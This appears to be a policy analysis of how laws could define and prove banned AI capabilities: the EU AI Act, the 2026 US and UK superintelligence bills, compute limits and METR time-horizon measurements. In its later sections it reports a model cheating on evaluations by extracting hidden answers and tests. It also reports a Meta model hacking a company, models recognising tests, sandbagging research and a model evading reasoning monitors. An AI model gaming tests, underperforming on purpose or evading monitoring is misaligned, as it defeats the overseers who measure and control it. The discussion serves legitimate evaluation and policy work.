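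This would work as a ban that depends on evidence and needs no definition of an agent. A developer could avoid the ban by keeping better records, which regulators would welcome. But records establish only that behavior has changed, not that the new behavior is safe. The paper is also wrong to present its conclusion as "the current legal position". The requirements it relies on do not yet apply to high-risk systems, because the European Union's 2026 amendments postponed them to the dates in the table.

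The amendments may exempt some drifting agents even after those dates. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as its design stays unchanged. An agent's memory can change its behavior without changing its design, so a provider could argue that such an agent remains exempt. The regulation's preamble gives that argument some support because it refers to significant changes in design.

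### Enforcement so far

An agent on the EU market in October 2026 must comply with the original bans and, if it deals with people or generates content, with the transparency rules. Providers of generative systems that were on sale before 2 August have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, even if another company built the agent.

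The amendments also divide supervision between the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's own agents. National authorities supervise most agents that other companies build on those models. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve data. METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation for much of this after the Hugging Face attack.

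As of early October 2026, no enforcement action against an AI agent under the Act was publicly known. No action can be brought under the high-risk rules before December 2027, and the technical standards that would help inspectors apply those rules were still in draft in April 2026. A case before December 2027 would more likely concern manipulation or a failure to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, and neither would require a court to decide what an agent is.

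## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models extra duties but lets them build and sell those models. Two bills introduced in 2026 would prohibit AI above a certain level of ability. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Both bills rely mainly on capability tests. The American bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on whether a system pursues goals, so the bill could ban an AI service while leaving a weak but fully autonomous agent legal.

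Sanders announced his bill on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The sponsors' summaries and the press reports don't all describe the bill in the same words, and even small differences matter because people who break the law could go to prison.

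### A definition that narrowed in three weeks

In early September, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, included systems that only equal human performance. Their press release of September 23, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, does not:

| Element | Early September summary | September 23 press release |
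|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Range of abilities | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Modified systems | Includes those that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the abilities | Not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | Able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
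| Danger to the US government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

Dropping "match" makes the biggest difference, because the early version would also have banned artificial general intelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the early definition covered Astra. Under the later definition, OpenAI could argue that Astra equals people in many fields but doesn't exceed them in most.

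Neither version specifies whether a system has to exceed average adults, trained professionals or the best expert in each field. A model may know more medicine than the average adult and still practice it worse than most doctors.

Whether a model outperforms humans in "most domains" also depends on how human ability is divided up. Suppose an agency lists ten domains, from mathematics and programming to teaching and negotiation, and a model beats professionals in four of them, including mathematics and programming. The model is legal because 40% is not most. If the agency then splits mathematics and programming into four subfields each, and the model beats professionals in all eight, the unchanged model is ahead in 10 of 16 domains, or 62.5%, and is now illegal.

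Neither the press release nor Stan's (2026) description of the bill's definition in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* mentions systems that someone could easily modify. If the definition leaves them out, a developer could argue that its model doesn't meet it until a customer adds tools, memory and an execution loop. Including them would require a court to decide how much modification is too much, as American judges did with smartphones and autodialing apps.

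A company could also divide the abilities between two models, one strong in the sciences and one in business and law, and have a small program send each request to the right model. Each model might then beat people in fewer than half of all domains. The early September summary includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, which might deter deliberate splitting. But companies also build specialized models because they are cheaper to run, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company split the abilities to evade the ban.

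### Systems that could disempower humanity

The second half of the definition is closer to the harm that the sponsors fear, but it is even harder to test. An inspector could not safely test directly whether a system could disempower humanity. The inspector would instead have to measure abilities that seem necessary, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and then judge whether together they would be enough. Experts disagree widely on that judgment.

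Whether a system is illegal also depends on the world outside it. If a government improved its defenses against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, a system that was illegal because it could overthrow that government might lose that ability and become legal.

The definition also leaves unclear how much human help a system can have and still meet it. Stan describes a system able to "plan and carry out" the destruction or disempowerment, which suggests the system does both itself. Casar's statement in the press release refers to superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". If a system can meet the definition with human help, the definition could cover one that only answers questions, because a terrorist could follow its instructions for making a virus.

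### Precursor traits

The bill would also prohibit less capable systems that have certain warning signs, which it calls "precursor" characteristics, Del Schlangen explains in Reason, an American libertarian magazine. The term covers anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six such traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the developer's company.

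Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five of these traits:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Weapons design is the easiest criterion to defend, because few harmless products need that ability. Deception is much broader. A poker program deceives its opponents when it bluffs, and any language model can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks for one. "Modifying its own functions" could describe an agent that edits a memory file it will read later. Tools that try hundreds of training settings and keep the best one already automate part of AI research.

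The research trait also conflicts with Drexler's argument for AI services, which includes services that develop others. The bill would prohibit the services that develop others because they would have the capacity to automate AI research.

If the six traits are only examples, the ban has no clear boundary, since the ability to read could also lead to superintelligence. A court would probably limit the ban to traits like those listed, but developers would have to guess how it would rule. The word "displays" could also mean that someone must have observed the trait, in which case a developer that never looked for it might stay within the law.

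According to the sponsors' summary, however, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and only superintelligence itself would have to be destroyed. A developer might therefore be able to report such a capability and train it out of the model under supervision. For that to work, the law would have to protect the developer from prosecution in the meantime, since possessing the system is already an offense.

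### The pause on advanced AI

A third restriction applies to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, the number the EU uses to identify models with systemic risk. The Standard reports that the House bill would have the new department's secretary adjust this threshold every year, which would help as training methods improve. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

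The restriction on modifying systems could make some products less safe. A developer that discovers its released model is helping people attack hospitals would normally retrain the model to refuse. This retraining is fine-tuning, so the developer would need an exception or have to rely on a filter outside the model. A strict regulator might treat the filter as a modification too.

The pause would begin at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan. Large government departments usually have vacancies, so someone would have to decide what "fully staffed" means. Congress could also prolong the pause without voting on it by refusing to fund hiring. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing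 a system publicly.

The American bill therefore combines several tests:

| Restriction | What brings a system under it | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban, first part | Exceeding people in most domains | Capability |
| Superintelligence ban, second part | Being able to destroy or disempower humanity | Capability |
| Precursor ban | Any one trait, such as the capacity to deceive people | Capability |
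| Pause | At least 10²⁵ operations in training | Architecture, as a proxy for capability |
| Charter and approval | The same threshold, then the department's rules | Architecture, then whatever the department chooses |

None of these is a behavior test, although the press release cites what AI models have done as a reason for the bill. The restrictions also do little to separate agents from services. These are the likely results for four systems:

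| System | Superintelligence ban | Precursor ban | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent on a small model that pays without asking | Not covered | Covered only if the ability to write false statements counts as deception | Not covered |
| Letter-translation service on a leading model | Covered only if the model exceeds people in most domains | Covered if the inspector tests the model alone | Probably covered |
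| System that designs and trains better models | Not covered for that reason alone | Covered | Depends on its training |
| Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals, at a superhuman level | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The invoice agent has the best chance of staying legal, although it is the only one of the four that is certain to spend money without supervision. The American bill would ban Scientist AI for being too capable, although the 2024 proposal to ban long-term planning agents would allow it at any size. The translation service might escape the precursor ban if inspectors tested only the product as sold, but its developer would still break the law by possessing the underlying model.

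### Prison for a capability nobody intended

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the sponsors' summary, which compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The Standard also mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry for some violations.

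The prison terms would apply to some reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and Schlangen objects to this. In American criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Someone who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is, but a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training, when they already possess it. Any developer of a leading model now knows of some risk that the next one will have a listed trait.

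The rule could discourage careful testing, because a company that finds a prohibited trait in its model has produced evidence against itself that poor testing might have missed. Prosecutors could argue that refusing to test is reckless, but they would have to prove that the company knew of the risk. Companies would have a better incentive if the law required testing and protected developers who report what they find and stop development.

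### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

In his Reason article of November 19, Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. He relies on the sponsors' statement, in their press release, that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. If the release is accurate, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

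On hacking, he is right. After the Hugging Face break-in, a court could hardly find that the models behind it lack the trait.

His argument about research is weaker. He suggests that today's models "automate" research whether or not they "greatly" accelerate it. But if automating any part of research were enough, the words "or greatly accelerate" would add little to the bill. A court that tried to give every word a purpose might read "automate" as doing all the research without people, which is close to Casar's description of AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". A model that does only part of the work would then count only if it made research much faster.

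Even on that reading, some current models might be covered. Schlangen cites an estimate, published by METR in early November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. If the rate doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI raised the rate by more than 50%. Jurors could reasonably disagree on whether that is "greatly".

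The phrases "could lead to" and "most domains" are vague, which is a serious weakness in a criminal statute because American courts apply the vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal laws. The hacking trait is clear enough, at least for the models behind the July attack, but it may be too broad.

Whether it is too broad depends on what the sponsors want. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons, so the sponsors may intend to stop some current systems. But Roll Call reports that he also told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. One model may help both a cancer researcher and a hacker. A law that bans possessing the model would stop both uses unless the developer could remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest.

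### The case for a broad line

Supporters can answer that a narrow definition would fail in the case that matters most. If superintelligence could overthrow a government, officials need to stop its developer before the system is built, when they can inspect only its predecessors. A ban on precursors gives officials a violation they can detect at that stage. It also covers the period in which AI might improve so quickly that a regulator's test results are out of date by the time they arrive.

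The sponsors point out that companies have already lost control of much weaker systems. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two supporters. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

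These are good reasons to act early, but they don't fully support the bill's definition. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the aim is to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". None of the agents in the 2026 incidents had to exceed people in most fields to get out of control. A system could also exceed people in most fields and remain under control if, for example, it only translates documents and has no tools. Intelligence is therefore a rough substitute for the sponsors' concern, which is whether people can control a system. The precursor list is closer to that concern because it includes hacking and deception.

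Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that a "more measured approach" is necessary. Casar has also heard from people, some in the technology industry, who oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the government to seek such an agreement, but the American restrictions would apply even without one.

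### The British bill

The British bill defines superintelligence by a system's power over institutions. It would cover a system with the capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. An inspector would not need to list domains or decide which people to compare the system with. The bill would allow a superhuman chess program, or one that predicts protein shapes better than any scientist.

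This also brings the definition closer to the problem of control, which motivated the proposal to ban long-term planning agents. But the British wording doesn't require the system to be an agent, so a tool that helped a person overthrow a government might qualify.

The five verbs are joined by "or", so the mildest could determine how far the ban extends. "Circumvent" is much milder than "neutralise". Software that hides a user's location can circumvent a government's block on a website, and OpenAI's agent got around refusals from the Australian government's Medicare statistics site. A British court would probably read the verbs together and conclude that circumventing authorities has to be about as serious as displacing them. A drafter could make this explicit by requiring that the authorities lose the ability to stop the system.

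Testing would be no easier than under the second half of the American definition. Whether a system could neutralize the authorities depends on how well prepared they are, and nobody can run the experiment in the real world. An inspector could test parts of this ability in a simulation, such as whether an agent resists being shut down, but the result would show only how the agent behaved in that simulation.

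ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* aims to prohibit superintelligence, monitor and restrict its less capable precursors, and prepare Britain to lead negotiations on an international agreement. The American bill would instead forbid anyone to possess a system with a precursor trait.

Mistakes do less harm under the British approach. If the definition of precursors is too broad, regulators will monitor some harmless systems, which costs the developers money but leaves the products available. The EU can use a very broad definition of AI for the same reason. However, a regulator might watch a precursor develop into something worse without acting in time, so much would depend on how quickly the regulator could move from monitoring to restriction.

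ControlAI wrote the draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and regards a national ban as a first step toward an international one. The bill is unlikely to pass because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one that does not come from the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, was scheduled for November 13, 2026.

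### Limits on computing and research

An international ban could avoid defining superintelligence by restricting access to what developers would need to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, took this approach in a draft international agreement published in November 2025. The draft limits training compute and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

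Governments that distrust one another would find a limit on training compute easier to enforce than one on capability. If one country claims that another's model exceeds people in most domains, the two could argue for years about which tests to use. They can check training compute against hardware records, as with the EU's threshold. The American bill's pause has the same advantage.

The restrictions on research would keep a compute limit useful for longer, because they would bar people from looking for more efficient training methods. But research is much harder to inspect than a data center. A mathematician can work on such methods with pencil and paper, and the result may look the same as work on reducing the computation needed for weather forecasts. The restrictions would also need a definition of dangerous research, which would have its own problems of overbreadth.

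A compute limit doesn't distinguish agents from services either. It would stop a very large predictor such as Scientist AI as readily as an agent trained to maximize profits, and it would allow a small agent with a bank account. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence of any kind, so it might not consider stopping the predictor a mistake. A legislature that wants powerful services without powerful agents would need an additional test.

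### Leaving the line to a regulator

Three American bills from December 2026 (SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER) would have a regulator evaluate models, with Congress setting a goal and officials working out the details. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also delegates a good deal, since its secretary would adjust the compute threshold and write the rules for charters, with advice from a board of experts.

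Delegation solves some of the problems of a fixed definition. Officials can change a threshold in months, while Congress did not update its 1991 definition of an autodialer for decades after callers had switched to other equipment. A regulator can also demand access to a model before release, hire people who can test it, and examine borderline products one by one. Developers could get an answer about a particular system before investing in it, which would reduce the uncertainty behind the vagueness objection.

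Bills can give regulators different amounts of discretion over definitions. The House version of the superintelligence bill lets the secretary adjust a number. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, defined advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also let the energy secretary propose a completely different definition by rule. That would allow the secretary to replace the compute threshold with a capability test if a reliable one became available. Even after *Loper Bright*, courts can still respect an agency's power to define terms when Congress has clearly delegated it.

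The regulator would still have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, how to measure them and what result counts as a failure. It could get stuck on pass/fail criteria, as California's DMV did with self-driving cars. A model may also detect that it is being tested.

Delegation also gives the decision to whoever appoints the regulator. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. A secretary who shared those views could raise the compute threshold until it covered nothing. The superintelligence ban would still be in the statute, but the same secretary would be responsible for enforcing it. Congress could limit this by letting the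 secretary lower the threshold freely but requiring a vote to raise it.

### A narrower bill for the next Congress

By the November 2026 elections, neither chamber had passed the American bill. The Senate version had gone to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

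In an interview released on November 11, Casar also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support, according to Reason. Schuett had suggested recursive self-improvement as an ability that legislators could define more easily than "generality". When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, but Schlangen points out that the term appears only once in that bill, which never defines it.

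Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A ban on that process would define prohibited AI by behavior, because it would outlaw one use of a model and leave the model legal for other work, such as translation or medical research. The ban would affect a small number of companies, and an inspector could check which programs had started the companies' training runs and who had approved those runs.

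The condition "without human input" would also be easy to evade. A developer could have an employee approve each new AI-designed experiment. If the bill instead covered any use of AI that greatly accelerates AI research, nominal approval would not exempt the developer, but the law might cover the programming tools that every AI company uses. A drafter could avoid both problems by requiring people to choose the research goals and to understand each major change before a new model is trained. Inspectors could test that understanding by questioning the employees who approved the changes.

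## GPT-5.6 Sol and the difficulty of proving a capability

Under the American superintelligence bill, people could go to prison for possessing a system with certain abilities, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the system has them. A number from a standard test looks easier to prove than a phrase such as "most domains". For AI agents, the best-known number is the time horizon, which METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, calculates from a large set of computer tasks. In June 2026, METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in that attack, and reported three very different answers from one evaluation.

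### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of those who succeed. METR then uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold for the model, and runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set. A program scores the results, and human reviewers examine runs that look like cheating.

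The last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. If *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve can be written as

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)ᵏ

The left side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *k* determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

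A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The invoice product that pays without asking could therefore run for years without attempting a long task, and a ban based on time horizons would leave it legal if its model was weak.

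### Three results for one model

METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

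Suppose a statute bans any agent with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. Sol's legal status would depend on how the inspector scored the runs in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Legal |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Illegal |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Illegal |

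METR normally counts cheating as failure. The second result is so uncertain because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The top of that result's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Lawyers could defend any of these scoring rules. OpenAI could argue that a model that finds the answer has not done the task. A prosecutor could reply that finding it took skill, and that lawmakers trying to ban dangerous agents have more reason to worry about a model that breaks into the test than about one that completes the assignment. If a ban counts cheating as failure and two models are equally able, the one that cheats more gets the lower horizon and is more likely to be legal.

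A statute could settle this by naming a scoring rule, but the two sides could still argue about which runs were cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

METR did conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A judge could hear that as expert opinion, but it would not establish whether Sol is above or below a 24-hour threshold. Either side might also question METR's independence, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended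 on non-public information. An official test would need a tester whose findings the developer cannot block.

### The 24-hour limit in court

Even if everyone agreed to count cheating as failure, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the 24-hour threshold. Treating each interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 12% chance that the true horizon is above 24 hours under the first scoring rule, and about 90% under the second. In a civil case, the government usually has to show that something is more likely than not, so the choice of scoring rule would decide the outcome. In a criminal trial, even the second rule would leave about a 10% chance that the model was legal, which would probably be enough for an acquittal.

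These figures account only for the uncertainty in METR's interval. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for Sol, so the statute sets its limit in a range where measurements are unreliable. One reason for this unreliability is that few people have done the longest tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

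*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another. Multiplying Sol's 11.3 hours by 2.3 gives 26 hours, which would make the model illegal even under the most lenient scoring rule. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the measure is better evidence about progress in general than about any one model, but a ban has to be enforced against particular models.

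Correcting a measurement error could also change whether a model is legal. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Under the invented statute, a model originally measured at 27 hours could have become legal that day, after its developer had already withdrawn it.

Sol's result is not unusually vague for a strong model. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

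Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by considering the method's known error rate and its acceptance among experts. A defense lawyer could quote METR's own warnings about error, and could call a critic such as Witkin to show that experts disagree about the method. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR has acknowledged the problem with the tasks. Researchers can still learn a good deal from an estimate that is too noisy to support a conviction.

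### Success rates, scaffolds and tasks

The invented statute specifies a 50% success rate, and choosing a different rate could change which models it bans. On its older set of tasks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A one-hour limit would therefore ban the model if the statute used the 50% rate but allow it if the statute used 80%.

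The two figures also determine the shape of the curve. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27 minutes, so

10.7ᵏ = 4, which gives *k* ≈ 0.58

Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the curve held at the extreme, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not report horizons at 99%, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

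The right success rate depends on the harm. A company that wants an agent to run its accounts needs high reliability, but an agent that breaks into computers may only need to succeed once. Repeated attempts at a task are not independent. If they were, an agent with a 50% chance each time would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts. GPT-5, however, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A court that wanted to know whether GPT-5 could do a particular two-hour task would therefore learn little from the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

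Doubling the time a task takes people also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. A small improvement in a model can therefore greatly lengthen its horizon if the horizon is in the 2-to-30-minute range. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 27 minutes, so a legislature that chose a stricter success rate to avoid uncertainty at long horizons might get an unstable limit at short ones.

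A statute must also specify the harness a model is tested with. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of what it had done. A law that set a threshold of 80% without specifying the harness could classify Astra either way.

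The foundation uses the standard harness to compare developers because it makes the comparison fairer. For a ban, the higher score is more relevant, because customers can use the better harness too. But a rule that counted the best available harness could make a model illegal when someone else improved a harness, much as a new app could turn a smartphone into an autodialer under the FCC's old reading of "capacity".

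Evaluators also have to choose the tasks. METR's are self-contained and scorable by a program, but much real work is neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, on research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

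By this evidence, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research was still below about four hours in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on test scores. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project, while a company's own staff already know it and work faster. A developer on trial could still present such records as evidence that its model was far below the limit.

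METR has since tried to make its tasks longer and less tidy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, reports METR's latest results, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

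These additions make the results more relevant to AI research but harder to use in court. When a program scores a task, both sides can rerun it and compare the outputs, but when METR's employees judge whether a model's work is useful, a developer can bring its own experts to disagree.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

When a model completes a task without cheating, testers know it can do that task with that scaffold. When it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. Similarly, a clean safety record can only put an upper bound on how often an agent misbehaves, by the rule of three.

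The simplest cause of a misleading failure is under-elicitation, in which testers don't get the model's best performance. They may have chosen an unsuitable scaffold or stopped the run too early. Anyone who had seen only Astra's 62.7% would have underestimated its ability on those puzzles by 37 percentage points. METR checks whether a model had enough room to finish its work, but it has limited time, while customers may spend months improving a scaffold after the model goes on sale.

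A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats, which makes this a particular problem for a law about agents.

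That study is from 2025, and newer models show stronger signs of recognizing tests. METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment in June. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra acknowledges more signs of test recognition than in its predecessor GPT-6 Astra. Recognizing a test doesn't by itself lower a score, and people who know they are taking an exam usually try harder.

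The greater difficulty for an inspector is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had one team prepare five models, some of which it had trained to do badly under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell those models from ones that were simply weaker. Further training with a single correct example consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

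These models underperformed because researchers had trained them to, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a commercial model would do so on its own. But it suggests that a court could not rely on an expert who had only looked at a model's answers. An inspector would need permission to train a copy of the model, which developers rarely give outsiders.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to prove a capability outside an experiment. OpenAI's more basic tests of biological knowledge found slightly worse results than for GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another outside evaluator, SecureBio, found improvements on some tests and worse results on others. The blogger thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and did worse on them, deliberately or not. Differences between the tests would also explain the results. A jury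 would have to choose between experts who had examined the same model and disagreed about whether it had improved.

Reading a model's written reasoning may help, and METR had access to Sol's. But OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor. METR wrote in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The same problem underlies the argument that nobody can safely test a capable long-term planner, but here it affects ordinary measurements of skill.

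### Who has to prove the capability

A legislature can deal with some of this uncertainty by assigning the burden of proof, requiring either the government to prove that a model is over the limit or the developer to prove that it isn't. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows the difference. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

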